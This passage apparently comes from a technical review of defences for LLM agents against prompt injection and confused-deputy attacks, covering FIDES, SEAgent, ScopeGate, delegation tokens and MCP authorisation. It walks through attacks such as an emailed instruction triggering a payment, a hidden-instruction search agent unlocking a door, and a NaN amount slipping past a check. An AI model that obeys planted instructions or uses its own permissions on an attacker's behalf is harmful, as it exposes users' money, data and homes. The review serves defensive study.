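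5. Before the email goes out, ordinary code checks that the planner chose the tool and the recipient without reading untrusted data. It also checks that the recipient may read the summary.

The planted instruction could still make the second model write a false or empty summary, but it couldn't add a recipient.

Some tasks require the planner to react to untrusted text, such as booking a meeting only if an email requests one. FIDES can have a second model read the text and answer yes or no, then show the planner only that answer. Costa and colleagues argue that a single bit is unlikely to carry an injected instruction.

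They tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attacker goals. Using GPT-4o, the systems completed these shares of tasks when there was no attack:

| Environment | Ordinary planner, no checks | Ordinary planner, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
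| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

When Costa and colleagues added attacks, 152 succeeded against the ordinary planner without checks. No attacks succeeded against either system with checks, after the researchers manually removed cases that the benchmark misjudged. Without checks, 21 attacks succeeded against FIDES, because the planner can choose to open a variable and read it.

On average across the four environments, FIDES with checks completed eight percentage points more tasks than the ordinary planner with checks, but 34 points fewer than the unguarded planner. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, its lead over the ordinary planner with checks grew to 16 points. Both models are old, and in the MAS-Guard comparison GPT-5.6-Terra lost only about seven points with FIDES, though on different tasks.

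The perfect security result depends on accurate labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, but a company wouldn't know in advance where attackers will place their instructions. They also tested the system without the restricted answer formats, such as yes or no, so the results don't show how safe or useful releasing information in those formats is.

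FIDES controls where data goes, but the planner's choice of actions can still reveal private information. If the planner books a meeting only when a private email requests one, anyone who can see the calendar learns something about the email. Costa and colleagues explain that to prevent this, the system would essentially have to ban publicly visible actions after any tool call that might read private data.

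Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, tested how well FIDES detects such indirect effects. In one of their 400 scenarios, a poisoned search result changes which tool the agent calls. In another, an agent saves a confidential revenue forecast to memory and puts it in a report three days later. FIDES had an F1 score of 0.52, compared with 0.93 for the researchers' own system, NeuroTaint. However, they built the benchmark themselves, and NeuroTaint examines an agent's records only after the run, too late to stop a leak.

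The memory failure also seems avoidable. Costa and colleagues' formal design labels stored data, so a company could preserve the labels by using memory software that saves each one with its text.

### Who may release data from a label

Declassification is the release of restricted data. *Agent libOS* draws on earlier research that classifies release policies by what information they cover, who may release it, where and when. For example, the head of research might approve the exact words "Improved login security" for one customer email this week.

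The authority should come from the data's owner or someone the owner has appointed. The marketing agent shouldn't have it, because a planted instruction could cause the agent to approve its own request. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) lets a model propose a release, but only trusted code can issue one, and only in a narrow format such as a file path or a time interval. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes a formal language for agents that includes an operation for marking data as trusted. If untrusted data caused the agent to reach that operation, the result remains untrusted. The operation also never makes secret data public, so marking a Titan bug report as trusted wouldn't allow anyone to publish it.

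An approval should also be narrow. In *APPA* (2026), it covers one tool call and leaves the label in place, so the next email needs a new approval. *Agent libOS* ties each release to the agent, the destination, the exact content and the current policy. If the marketing agent edited the approved sentence, it would have to request a new approval. Neither the label nor the approval can control what customers do with the email after they receive it.

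People can't review every labelled message, so some systems automate the easy cases. *Kairos* (2026) refuses actions that a rule forbids, releases those that its policy supports, and defers the rest. For example, it releases a request that sends only public data to an address named in the user's task, but defers the same request if the address came from an email.

*SafeFlow* (Dai, Ying and colleagues, 2026) applies similar rules to whole multi-agent workflows. The system holds irreversible actions until it has checked the data's path through all the agents. It always blocks protected data from leaving the system, and it releases other irreversible actions only if the task requires them and the target is authorised. A model's explanation can't remove a label. Across four benchmarks, SafeFlow reduced average attack success from 69.3% to 12.7%, with false-positive rates of 4.6% to 7.2%. It added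 8.8 seconds to each harmful workflow. A language model helps assign the initial labels, and its mistakes can still lead to wrong decisions.

It is hard to tell whether a sentence like "Improved login security" still reveals anything restricted. *APPA* allows fixed programs to remove secrets before release, but deleting the word "Titan" wouldn't remove a description of the project. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes a separate model that compares the proposed text with the restricted records behind it, which could catch a paraphrased secret. This model would have to read the research department's records, so the research department should run it. The model could also make mistakes, so a company that lets it approve releases gives up the certainty of a fixed rule.

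Small releases can also add up. A nine-digit social security number has at most a billion possible values, so 30 well-chosen yes-or-no answers are enough to identify it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests labels that estimate how much information an output contains about its source, but presents this as a direction for research. Until such labels exist, an owner who allows automatic yes-or-no answers about private records can at least limit how many answers the system gives about each record.

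## How one agent acts with another agent's permissions

Labels can stop restricted data from reaching the wrong people, but an attacker may instead want an agent to take an action, such as making a payment or opening a door. An agent with permission to take that action becomes a confused deputy if it does so for someone who lacks that permission.

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) illustrates the problem with an incident from about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Customers could run a compiler, which translates source code into a working program, and could name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a system directory, so it had permission to write there (EPFL). The same directory contained the company's billing file. One customer named the billing file as the place for the debugging output. The operating system found that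 the compiler had permission to write to that file and let it overwrite the billing records.

UT Austin's lecture on the case, *The Confused Deputy*, points out that the compiler had two sources of authority. It could write to the customer's files on the customer's behalf and to the system's files for its own record-keeping. The operating system checked whether the compiler had permission, but not whose permission it was using.

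Hardy concluded that computers need capabilities, which are references to resources that also carry permission to use them. With capabilities, the customer would have had to give the compiler one for the debugging file, and no ordinary customer would have had one for the billing file. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, reviewed 89 sources and found no agent framework that enforces the use of capabilities all the way from the user to the final tool.

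### The formal condition

Siu and colleagues express the problem with a set $R$ of permitted accesses. An agent is a confused deputy when it accesses a target at a user's request and

$$(s_{\text{user}}, s_{\text{target}}) \notin R \quad \text{but} \quad (s_{\text{agent}}, s_{\text{target}}) \in R.$$

The agent has permission to access the target, but the user does not. In one example, an employee asks for everyone's salaries. The employee has no access to the human resources database, but the agent does, because it needs the database for administrative tasks. If the agent runs the query, it uses its own permission when it should use the employee's.

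Siu and colleagues classify this as a failure of source authorisation, their rule that instructions must come from authenticated sources. However, the employee is authenticated, so the request passes that rule as they define it. Their rule on where data may flow could catch the query, but only if the software treats the query's text as coming from the employee rather than the agent. A developer should therefore test the condition above directly.

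The condition also depends on correctly identifying who made the request. In the staff database example, a planted instruction can take effect during a manager's session. A check against the manager's permissions will let the query through, because the manager is allowed to read the private table. The condition is met only if "user" means the attacker who wrote the instruction.

For this reason, limiting an agent to its user's permissions isn't enough. The manager is allowed to read the private table, but asked only for statistics about departments.

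### From a summary of invoices to a payment

Surapani and colleagues describe one such case in six steps. The first two columns of the table follow their account, and the third lists safeguards that they or other researchers have proposed.

| Step | What happens | What could stop the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A user asks the orchestrator to summarise the invoices in an inbox | Nothing is wrong yet, but software can record that the task is read-only |
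| 2 | The orchestrator reads an email that contains an attacker's text | A detector can remove the text, or software can label it untrusted |
| 3 | The text asks for a payment | A well-trained model can ignore it, or a design like FIDES can hide it from the planner |
| 4 | The orchestrator passes the request to a finance agent without the read-only limit | A guardrail can compare the request with the recorded task and block it |
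| 5 | The payment tool receives a valid credential and submits the payment | A check on the tool can reject an unknown payee or an excessive amount |
| 6 | The payment service verifies the credential | The service can demand evidence that the user authorised this payment |

At steps 2 and 3, the defence has to recognise the attacker's text or keep it from influencing the orchestrator. A check at step 4 can block the payment without examining the text, because a read-only task never includes a payment. This works only if the software records the task's limits before the orchestrator opens the email, since the attacker's text could influence a model that wrote them afterwards.

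The check at step 5 depends on the details of the payment. A list of approved suppliers would stop a transfer to an unknown account, but it wouldn't stop an approved supplier from adding a request for early payment to an otherwise normal invoice.

Surapani and colleagues describe a similar attack that the safeguards stop. A user asks a calendar assistant to summarise the week's meetings, and one invitation contains an instruction to email the user's salary details to an outside address. The software has given the assistant permission only to read that week's calendar, so it refuses the assistant's request to read the salary record and then its request to send the email. It can refuse both without recognising the invitation as malicious. This is a worked example, not an experiment, so it doesn't show how often real software would record the right limits.

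Surapani and colleagues also use the example to compare where the check could go. A guard beside the model receives the proposed email but may have no record that an invitation prompted it. It also misses calls that another agent makes to the email tool by a different route. A check on the email tool can block outside addresses, but it can't distinguish this email from one the user requested. A guard at the orchestrator can, if it has the task's history, but only a check at the email service can stop a call that has bypassed the orchestrator. They therefore recommend using several of these checks together.

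### Why a valid credential proves too little

At step 6 of the invoice case, the payment service receives a genuine credential from a program that is allowed to use it. The credential shows which program is calling, or at least that the caller has the right key, but not that a person wanted the payment.

How much a credential proves depends on its type. An API key is a secret string that works for anyone who has it, so the service can't distinguish the intended agent from an attacker who stole it. With OAuth, a common standard for giving one program limited access to another, the credential can include a scope such as "send email". The scope doesn't normally specify which email, to whom or for what task.

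On Amazon's Bedrock Agents platform, each agent runs under a service role, an identity with its own list of permitted actions. The platform checks every call against that list and can attribute the call to the role. But according to Surapani and colleagues, this identity doesn't include the user the agent is acting for. When one agent calls another, the second uses the permissions granted to its own role rather than a narrower version of what the user authorised.

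This also makes incidents hard to investigate. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 industry survey in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their environments. In the invoice case, the payment service's log might contain only a successful payment by the finance agent.

### A search agent that unlocks the door

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates one agent acting with another agent's permissions. It defines privilege escalation as any action, including a message to another agent, that exceeds the minimum needed for the user's request.

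In their demonstration, a user installs a web search agent from an outside source on a system that already has an agent for controlling smart locks. The search agent can't operate the locks, but its developer has given it hidden instructions to request, each time the user searches, that the front door be unlocked. The search agent sends this request to all the other agents, and the lock agent carries it out.

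Ji and colleagues found that instructions hidden in search results could also make a non-malicious search agent send the same request. They reproduced these attacks on other multi-agent systems, including one in which agents send messages to each other individually instead of broadcasting every message.

Their defence, SEAgent, uses mandatory access control, in which a central policy applies to every program and the programs can't change it. The security system SELinux does this for Linux computers. SEAgent would handle the request to open the door in five steps:

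1. Before use, the owner labels the agents, tools and databases. The search agent is "unfiltered" because nobody has verified it, and the tool that unlocks the door has high sensitivity.
2. When the user starts a search, SEAgent starts a graph of who has passed information to whom. It contains a link from the user to the search agent.
3. The search agent writes to the lock agent, and SEAgent adds this link to the graph.
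4. The lock agent tries to unlock the door. SEAgent holds the call and compares the path with its policies. One policy forbids any path from an unfiltered agent to a tool whose sensitivity isn't low, regardless of how many agents lie between them.
5. SEAgent blocks the call and warns the user.

The lock agent is trusted and has permission to open the door, so ordinary access control would allow the call. SEAgent blocks it because the path began with an agent that shouldn't be able to cause this action. If an honest search agent had passed on an instruction from a web page, this policy wouldn't apply, but another policy forbids paths from unfiltered outside content to sensitive actions.

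The owner can also have SEAgent ask the user instead of blocking an action. The user can then allow the action once or permanently. If no policy matches, SEAgent allows the action, so a missing policy or a wrong label can let an unsafe action through.

SEAgent clears the graph and the agents' context after each request, so that a web search for one request doesn't block an unrelated action in a later one. If a later request depends on earlier information, a separate model retrieves the relevant entries, and SEAgent restores their origins to the graph.

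### What SEAgent stopped and what it cost

Ji and colleagues compared SEAgent with an unprotected agent and with IsolateGPT, an earlier defence that runs each tool in its own compartment. The table gives attack success rates, with ranges showing how the rates differ across kinds of harm.

| Test | Unprotected | IsolateGPT | SEAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent: tool output requests a harmful action | 7–22% | 0% | 0% |
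| InjecAgent: tool output requests private data | 43–46% | 0% | 0% |
| Extended InjecAgent: poisoned database | 50–80% | 3–55% | 0% |
| AgentDojo: all four environments | 39.1% | 0.8% | 0% |

The attack success rate against IsolateGPT varied widely depending on which component read the poisoned data. Attacks succeeded 43% to 55% of the time when the central planner read it, and 3% to 6% of the time when a tool's compartment did.

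These benchmarks test single agents. Ji and colleagues had no large benchmark for attacks between agents, so the smart-lock case is the only evidence that SEAgent stops such attacks. All the results also assume that the labels are correct. A language model proposed the labels and people corrected them, which is practical for 80 tools but harder for a company whose tools change every week.

To measure utility, Ji and colleagues used API-Bank, a benchmark of harmless tool tasks. After they rewrote each task as a single request, SEAgent did about as well as the unprotected agent:

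| Tools needed | Unprotected | IsolateGPT | SEAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 70.3% | 54.0% | 74.7% |
| Two | 79.3% | 37.3% | 71.3% |
| Three or more | 63.4% | 37.3% | 67.9% |

SEAgent wrongly blocked only two tasks. In both, the agent had consulted Wikipedia, which was labelled "unfiltered", before trying to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted. That would remove the false alarms, but anyone can edit Wikipedia, so planted instructions could then get through.

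In the original version of the benchmark, where tasks continue over several messages, removing SEAgent's memory component lowered its average correctness from 73.0% to 68.3%, which Ji and colleagues call a modest difference. But on tasks that need two tools, correctness fell from 74.4% to 50.0%. A task with one tool took 5.8 seconds instead of 1.8.

In the multi-agent tests, SEAgent raised overall success from 72.0% to 74.2% on travel tasks and from 52.5% to 63.1% on mortgage tasks. It also used 32% fewer tokens on travel tasks and 39% fewer on mortgage tasks, because the memory component shortened the agents' context. The policy checks took 3 to 6 milliseconds on average. But the tools in these tests were simulated, and Ji and colleagues ran them without labels or policy enforcement, so the results don't show how often SEAgent would block legitimate work between agents.

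Another of their attacks suggests where actions might be wrongly blocked. They tested CaMeL, a defence in which one model fixes the order of the tool calls from the user's request alone, and a separate model processes untrusted text. A homeowner asked the agent to give their daughter access to the front door, using her ID from a recent message. An attacker had added a different ID to the message. CaMeL followed the correct plan, reading the message and then granting access, but it used the attacker's ID.

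SEAgent's standard policy would stop this attack if the message tool had the labels "external" and "unfiltered". It would also stop the same request when the message was genuine, because the path would be identical. A check has to examine the ID to tell the two apart.

### Having a tool and being entitled to use it

Software for building agents often lacks checks of this kind. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) examined the public code of three widely used examples, LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex, and a toolkit from the payment company Stripe. All three let developers choose which tools an agent has, but by default none checks whether a particular call is allowed with the values the model has supplied.

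Mellafe Zuvic calls the choice of tools a "capability gate". The term is easy to confuse with Hardy's capabilities, which tie permission to one particular resource, whereas a capability gate only makes a tool available to the agent.

Suppose a shop gives an agent a refund tool. The capability gate checks that the agent may issue refunds, but authorisation must also confirm that it may refund 80 dollars to this customer for this order. Checking the format of the arguments can't confirm this, because an attacker's account number has the same format as a customer's.

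In LangChain's usual process, the model names a tool and supplies its arguments. The framework finds the tool by name, in common cases checks the form of the arguments, and runs the tool. Stripe's toolkit lets developers restrict which kinds of action the model can take and what the API key can access. Within those restrictions, it passes on the amount, customer and currency that the model chose.

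These findings concern default settings in particular versions of the public code, and a developer can add human approval or other checks. Mellafe Zuvic didn't examine the internal code of Stripe's remote service. He claims only that the frameworks leave this check to the developer, not that they contain a software flaw.

His own control, ScopeGate, examines each call after the model proposes it and before the tool runs. It requires that

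- the policy lists the tool;
- restricted arguments, such as an account number, have approved values;
- any amount of money is a real number between zero and a set limit;
- calls that need protection against accidental repetition carry a unique key.

If any test fails or causes an error, ScopeGate blocks the call. The operator has to write the policy without using any model output. Otherwise, an injected instruction could add the attacker's account to the approved list before requesting a payment to it.

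Mellafe Zuvic demonstrated the gap with a fixed model output containing a call to change a merchant's payout account to the attacker's. LangChain's normal process made the change in a simulated payment system, while ScopeGate blocked the identical call. ScopeGate also blocked 48 prepared attempts to bypass it. In a further test, an attacking model received the reason for each refusal and could adapt over 40 rounds. ScopeGate blocked all 29 of its unauthorised attempts.

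The prepared attempts had exposed an error in an earlier version of ScopeGate. A program can represent an invalid amount as NaN ("not a number"), and any comparison with NaN is false. The earlier version checked whether the amount was above the limit, so a payment with a NaN amount passed. ScopeGate now allows a payment only if a check confirms that the amount is within the range.

There is little evidence on how often controls such as ScopeGate block harmless calls. ScopeGate allowed all ten in one test, but a control that blocks a quarter of harmless calls would still allow all ten about 6% of the time.

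ScopeGate also doesn't check where a request came from. If the approved supplier in the invoice case asked for early payment and the amount was below the limit, ScopeGate would allow the payment. SEAgent could block it because the request came from an email, but it would also block payments the user had asked the agent to make from emailed invoices. An owner could combine the two, for example by requiring confirmation when untrusted text leads to a payment, even if the payee is on the list.

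### When the reviewing agent is compromised

Many systems have one agent review another's work before the system acts on it. In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when this review fails. They call their approach structural containment because it limits the damage even if the system can't prevent an agent from being compromised.

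The system has four parts. A Supervisor, which is ordinary code, passes a task to a Researcher that retrieves information. A Validator approves or rejects the task, and an Executor carries out approved tasks on a database of 1,000 email records. The Researcher and Validator both run on the open model Gemma 4 31B. Of the 60 tasks, 36 are safe and 24 are unsafe. Each condition ran three times.

Before acting, the Executor can require a single-use signed token that ties an approval to a particular task, and a policy check that independently decides whether the action is permitted.

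Safin and colleagues tested two attacks. In "memory poisoning", they replaced the Validator with a program that approved everything and had the secret key for signing tokens. In "agent hijacking", the Researcher retrieved a document containing a false claim that the task was already approved. In some hijacking runs, they added an Observer, which used the same model to remove such claims before the Validator read them.

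| Attack | Executor's checks | Unsafe tasks carried out | Unsafe tasks approved by the Validator | Safe tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory poisoning | Off | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Memory poisoning | On | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Agent hijacking | Off | 0% | 0% | 59.3% |
| Agent hijacking | On | 0% | 0% | 49.1% |
| Agent hijacking, with Observer | On | 0% | 4.2% | 7.4% |

Under memory poisoning, the Executor's checks stopped every unsafe task even though the Validator approved them all. To find out which check was responsible, Safin and colleagues ran each one once on its own. The policy check stopped every unsafe task, but the signed token stopped none because the attacker had the key and could sign a false approval. A token might still stop attackers who don't have the key, but this experiment didn't test that.

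The drop from 100% to 0% partly reflects how the test was set up. The 100% follows from replacing the Validator with a program that approves everything. The main policy used the same labels that determined which tasks were unsafe, so the 0% shows that the Executor enforced a correct policy, but not that it could identify unsafe tasks itself.

Safin and colleagues therefore wrote a second policy, a list of permitted actions and resources that didn't use the labels. It also stopped every unsafe task and agreed with the labels in all 60 cases. This shows a limit of the test, because a fixed list can classify every task correctly only if no action in the test is right for one request and wrong for another. The experiment doesn't include a pair of tasks like those possible in the invoice case, where a payment might be legitimate if the user requests it and an attack if the request comes from an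 email.

Under agent hijacking, no unsafe task got past the Validator, so the Executor's checks had nothing to stop. The Validator also rejected about half of the safe tasks, apparently because it treated the false approval as suspicious. The Observer reduced this to 7.4%, but it also led the Validator to approve about three of the 72 unsafe trials. The Executor stopped those few trials. These are the only cases in the main results where the checks stopped a mistake that a model had actually made.

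### Better models or outside checks

Differences between models are the strongest evidence that training can help. Mellafe Zuvic reports an earlier test of 27 models in which injected instructions asked for unauthorised actions. On average, 12 cheaper models suited to high-volume work attempted the action in 60.3% of trials, compared with 18.9% for 15 flagship models. Rates for individual models ranged from 0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to 100% for GPT-4o-mini.

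However, a good result on one kind of attack may not carry over to another. In a related test, Gemma 3 12B ignored every crude injection, but it attempted the same action in 57% of trials when the action appeared necessary for the user's task.

Even a low failure rate can be a problem if the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of success, an attacker has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. Surapani and colleagues therefore consider a small failure rate acceptable when the result is bad text but not when it is an irreversible action. They want training to reduce the number of bad requests and an outside check to make the final decision.

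Training optimises an imperfect measure of what developers want, so a model's objective isn't a reliable guide to what its user has authorised. Outside checks have a similar problem, because a written policy is also an imperfect measure of what the owner wants, and the check will enforce the policy's mistakes every time.

More training also can't supply information the model doesn't have. The lock agent received a request to open the door, with no indication that the user had asked only for a web search. A more cautious model could have asked the user first. If the software had passed on the original request, even an ordinary model might have noticed the mismatch.

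The outside checks have a matching weakness. SEAgent, ScopeGate and the Executor's policy check all reduced successful attacks to zero in tests where someone had already supplied suitable labels, approved values or permissions. These results are good evidence that ordinary code can enforce a rule when a model has been deceived, but much weaker evidence that an owner can write rules that distinguish the daughter's ID from the attacker's, or a payment the user requested from one requested in an email.

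The case for giving a check outside the model the final say is strong for payments, deletions and door locks, because a model's mistake there can't be undone. A model is more useful for judging whether an action fits the task. Its objection can stop the action or send it to a person, but its approval shouldn't override the outside check.

Surapani and colleagues recommend that people approve high-risk actions, but they warn that a bare "Allow this action?" prompt can turn the person into another confused deputy. In the invoice case, the approval request should show the payee and the amount, and show that the user asked only for a summary and that the instruction to pay came from an email. The user could then refuse the payment, correct it or approve it once.

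## Delegating limited authority along a chain of agents

In the invoice case, the user had asked only for a summary, but the finance agent could make the payment because it used all the permissions of its own role. A safer design attaches the user's authority to the task. Under the rule of attenuation, an agent that passes the task on may narrow this authority but never widen it.

### What the agents may do for one task

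Suppose that a user called Maria lets the agents read invoices so that they can write her summary. The orchestrator has permission to read and pay invoices in its normal work, and the finance agent can read, pay and refund. The authority for this task is the intersection of the three sets, meaning the actions that appear in all of them:

$$\{\text{read}\} \cap \{\text{read, pay}\} \cap \{\text{read, pay, refund}\} = \{\text{read}\}$$

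If an attacker's email asks for a payment, the finance agent's call fails because "pay" isn't in the result.

Each agent can narrow the authority further. If the orchestrator needs only the March invoices, it can restrict the finance agent to those. In general, if $A_k$ is what the $k$-th agent may do for the task and $P_{k+1}$ is what the next agent may do in its normal work, then

$$A_{k+1} \subseteq A_k \cap P_{k+1}.$$

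The company that runs the agents can also limit their authority. Surapani and colleagues treat the company as a separate source of limits between the user and the orchestrator, because a user may request something that company policy forbids. If the company bars agents from invoices in legal disputes, Maria can't delegate access to those invoices even if she can read them herself.

Two delegation chains can lead to the same agent. Maria's task may reach a finance agent with permission to read, while a colleague's task reaches it with permission to pay. If the agent pooled the two grants, text in Maria's invoices could trigger a payment on her colleague's authority. The agent therefore has to keep the grants separate.

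Attenuation also can't stop misuse of authority that was properly granted. If Maria had asked the agents to pay the March invoices, an attacker could try to change the account number on one. Surapani and colleagues propose keeping one record of who passed authority to whom and another of where each piece of content came from. A check would use the first record to determine what the agents may do, and the second to decide whether the text that prompted an action should be allowed to trigger it.

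### What a delegation token records

The invoice database receives a request from the finance agent and has no direct evidence of what Maria allowed. A delegation token, a signed record that travels with the task, can supply this evidence. Maria's might contain:

| Field | Example | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | Maria, accounts department | A log that names only the finance agent |
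| Task | Summarise the March invoices | Use of the token for a different job |
| Scope | Read invoices dated 1–31 March | Payments, or access to other months |
| Expiry | 10:15 today | Use of a forgotten or stolen token next week |
| Each hop | Maria → orchestrator → finance agent | Authority that nobody can trace to a person |
| Holder | The finance agent's identity | Use by another program that copies the token |
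| Signature | A code computed from all the other fields | Changes to any of them |

Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, describe a broker that issues such tokens and checks every tool call. With their design, Maria's request would go as follows:

1. Maria signs in, and the broker issues a token that lets the orchestrator read invoices.
2. The orchestrator requests a token for the finance agent. The broker confirms that the orchestrator is the holder of the first token, then issues a second one with the same or a narrower scope, a short lifetime and the finance agent's identity.
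3. The finance agent sends its query to the broker with this second token.
4. The broker verifies the signature, confirms that nobody has revoked the token, compares the caller with the named holder, and tests the query against every restriction. If any check fails, it blocks the query.
5. The broker forwards the query to the database and adds the chain of delegation to a tamper-evident log.

No language model takes part in the checks. For the signature, the broker computes a code $t$ from the token's contents $m$ and a secret key $K$:

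$$t = \text{HMAC}_K(m)$$

HMAC is a standard function whose output nobody can feasibly predict without the key. If the finance agent changes "read" to "pay", the code no longer matches the contents, and the agent can't compute one that does.

The database can't verify this code itself unless it also has the key. It can rely on the broker's check as long as it accepts queries only from the broker. Alternatively, the issuer can use a public-key signature, which anyone can verify but only the issuer can produce. This suits services that belong to another company.

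### What frameworks and standards provide

Dantuluri and Sundi looked for these protections in three frameworks for building agents, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, and in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect agents to tools. They ran LangGraph with a fixed script in place of a language model, inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and read MCP's July 2026 rules on authorisation. They derived eight requirements from the attacks they wanted to prevent:

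| Requirement | Does MCP meet it? |
|---|---|
| Authority traces back to a person's grant | Partly |
| Each delegation can only narrow authority | No |
| A token works only for the program that received it | Partly |
| Tokens expire quickly | Yes |
| Keys change automatically | Partly or no |
| Revocation reaches the services that check tokens | Partly or no |
| A tamper-evident log covers every privileged action | Partly or no |
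| Software outside the model makes the decision | Partly |

The three frameworks met none of the eight by default, but a developer can add the missing protections. Some entries say "partly or no" because the paper rates MCP differently in two tables.

MCP's main protection is that each token works with only one server, so a token for the calendar server fails at the payroll server. But MCP has no rule that narrows authority when one agent delegates to another, and no record of the whole chain. Many servers also don't use the existing protections. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a study by Zhou and colleagues in which over 40% of 7,973 public MCP servers offered tools without authentication. All 119 tested servers that used OAuth had at least one authentication flaw.

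Older standards supply most of the missing parts separately. OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, published in 2020, lets a program exchange one token for another that records whom the program is acting for. Dantuluri and Sundi judge that this meets the requirement to trace authority but only partly ensures that authority narrows. SPIFFE gives each program a verifiable identity and automatically changes the program's keys. Macaroons and Biscuit are token formats that let any holder add a restriction but let nobody remove one.

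A comparison of nine standards found that none meets all eight requirements. It also found no standard way to combine their parts so that each delegation produces a short-lived token with narrower authority that works for only one agent and is checked by software outside the model. MCP's rules build on OAuth 2.1, which is still a draft. The comparison leaves out Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol designed for communication between agents.

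### How well the broker worked

Dantuluri and Sundi tested their broker against four threats: misuse of an agent's legitimate authority, token theft, privilege escalation, and a compromised sub-agent. All four succeeded in a simple system where every agent shared one broad credential, but the broker blocked them all. It also resisted 11 attacks on its own design, such as removing a restriction or using a token derived from a revoked one.

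The broker accepted none of 200,000 random or altered tokens. This result adds little beyond confirming that the code checks signatures, since a guess has practically no chance of matching a correct one.

In 2,000 simulated cases, a compromised sub-agent with the shared credential could take all 8,100 actions possible in the environment. With the broker, it could take only 1.5 on average, because that was the average size of the tasks that the simulation assigned. As with SEAgent and ScopeGate, the protection depends on how well people write the grants. If a developer delegated 500 actions for convenience, a hijacked agent could take all 500.

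The claim to block misuse of legitimate authority has the same limit, because the broker can stop only misuse that exceeds the grant. A further test confirmed that a stolen token also works if the thief can impersonate the agent it belongs to.

Each check took about 2.6 microseconds and each new token about 5.4, compared with roughly 190 milliseconds for a guard model in the authors' commercial product. These times come from a laptop and exclude the network delay, which could be much longer if the broker is remote. Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles. They haven't released the test code or tested the broker with a live language model.

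### What official guidance asks for

Governments have begun to recommend similar controls. The most detailed official text is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with two American agencies and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA (2026), one of the American agencies, announced the text's release on 1 May.

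The agencies want each agent to be a distinct principal with its own cryptographic keys, and organisations to deny access to any agent missing from a trusted registry. Credentials should expire when the job is complete. Agents shouldn't change their own privileges, and they shouldn't start unapproved delegations without "explicit expiry timers and recorded grant chains". A central service should verify identity and authorisation for each request, and a person should approve any high-impact action beforehand.

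These recommendations closely match the requirements in *Delegation Without Trust*, but the agencies don't define a common token that would let one company's service verify another company's chain of grants. The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out letting agents handle payments or private staff records.

The American standards institute, NIST, is at an earlier stage. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) outlined a possible project in a February draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. They asked industry and government how organisations should identify, authenticate and control agents that can access company systems with little supervision, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*.

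Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the paper received more than 600 formal responses. One respondent, the company Project Navi, proposed running an untrusted agent, a broker and a privileged program in separate containers, with time-limited grants of authority between them. In a post based on the responses, NIST noted that many of the problems with agents' identities have existed in identity management for decades. The project is still open for comments, and NIST promises in *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* to release material and review feedback on a rolling basis.

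Neither document is binding. The agencies' guidance consists of recommendations "of a general nature", and NIST uses its paper to propose a project and ask for comments. Both documents may still influence contracts. Zuplo, which sells software for controlling access to tools, expects companies to ask for similar controls in their security reviews by the end of 2026.

### When the answer needs data the user may not see

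Strict intersection can block legitimate work. Suppose Maria asks for the average salary in her department. She isn't allowed to read individual salaries, so the agents acting for her can't read them either and can't calculate the average, even if the company would let her see it.

One remedy is to create a separate operation, "average salary by department", and let Maria use it. This is safer than giving her task access to the salary table, which would also solve the problem but expose every row to a hijacked agent. The human resources service reads the rows on its own authority and returns one number, so Maria's authority covers only the result. According to ADAPT's *Agentic AI will break security models built for human users*, industry guidance from the group CoSAI supports this separation, recommending that an agent's own permissions be kept apart from those it uses on behalf of a user.

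Ordinary code should do the calculation, because a language model that read the table could reveal individual rows. The owner also has to decide which results are safe to release, because the subtraction that exposes a record in encrypted counts also works on averages. If ten people earn 50,000 dollars on average and the average falls to 49,000 when one leaves, anyone can work out what that person earned:

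$$10 \times 50{,}000 - 9 \times 49{,}000 = 59{,}000$$

A minimum group size of five wouldn't prevent this. Publishing averages only once a year would make it harder, since several people may have joined or left in the meantime, but the figures would often be out of date.

Reid and colleagues describe a related method for agents from different companies, in which an agent proves a claim without revealing the data behind it. For example, a buyer's agent could prove that it has enough money for a purchase without disclosing its balance. These methods often use cryptography, and someone still has to define each claim in advance. A company that expects many different questions could spend a lot of time writing and reviewing these definitions.

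### Revoking authority while a task is running

A user may withdraw or reduce authority after agents have started work. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a buyer authorises an agent to spend 20,000 dollars on server hardware. The negotiation takes several days, and in that time the buyer notices that the limit should have been 10,000 and corrects it. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit.

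They recommend checking authority again at every privileged action. Rechecking a signed token that contains the buyer's limit isn't enough, because its signature stays valid after the buyer changes the limit elsewhere. The service has to look up the current limit or rely on the token to expire.

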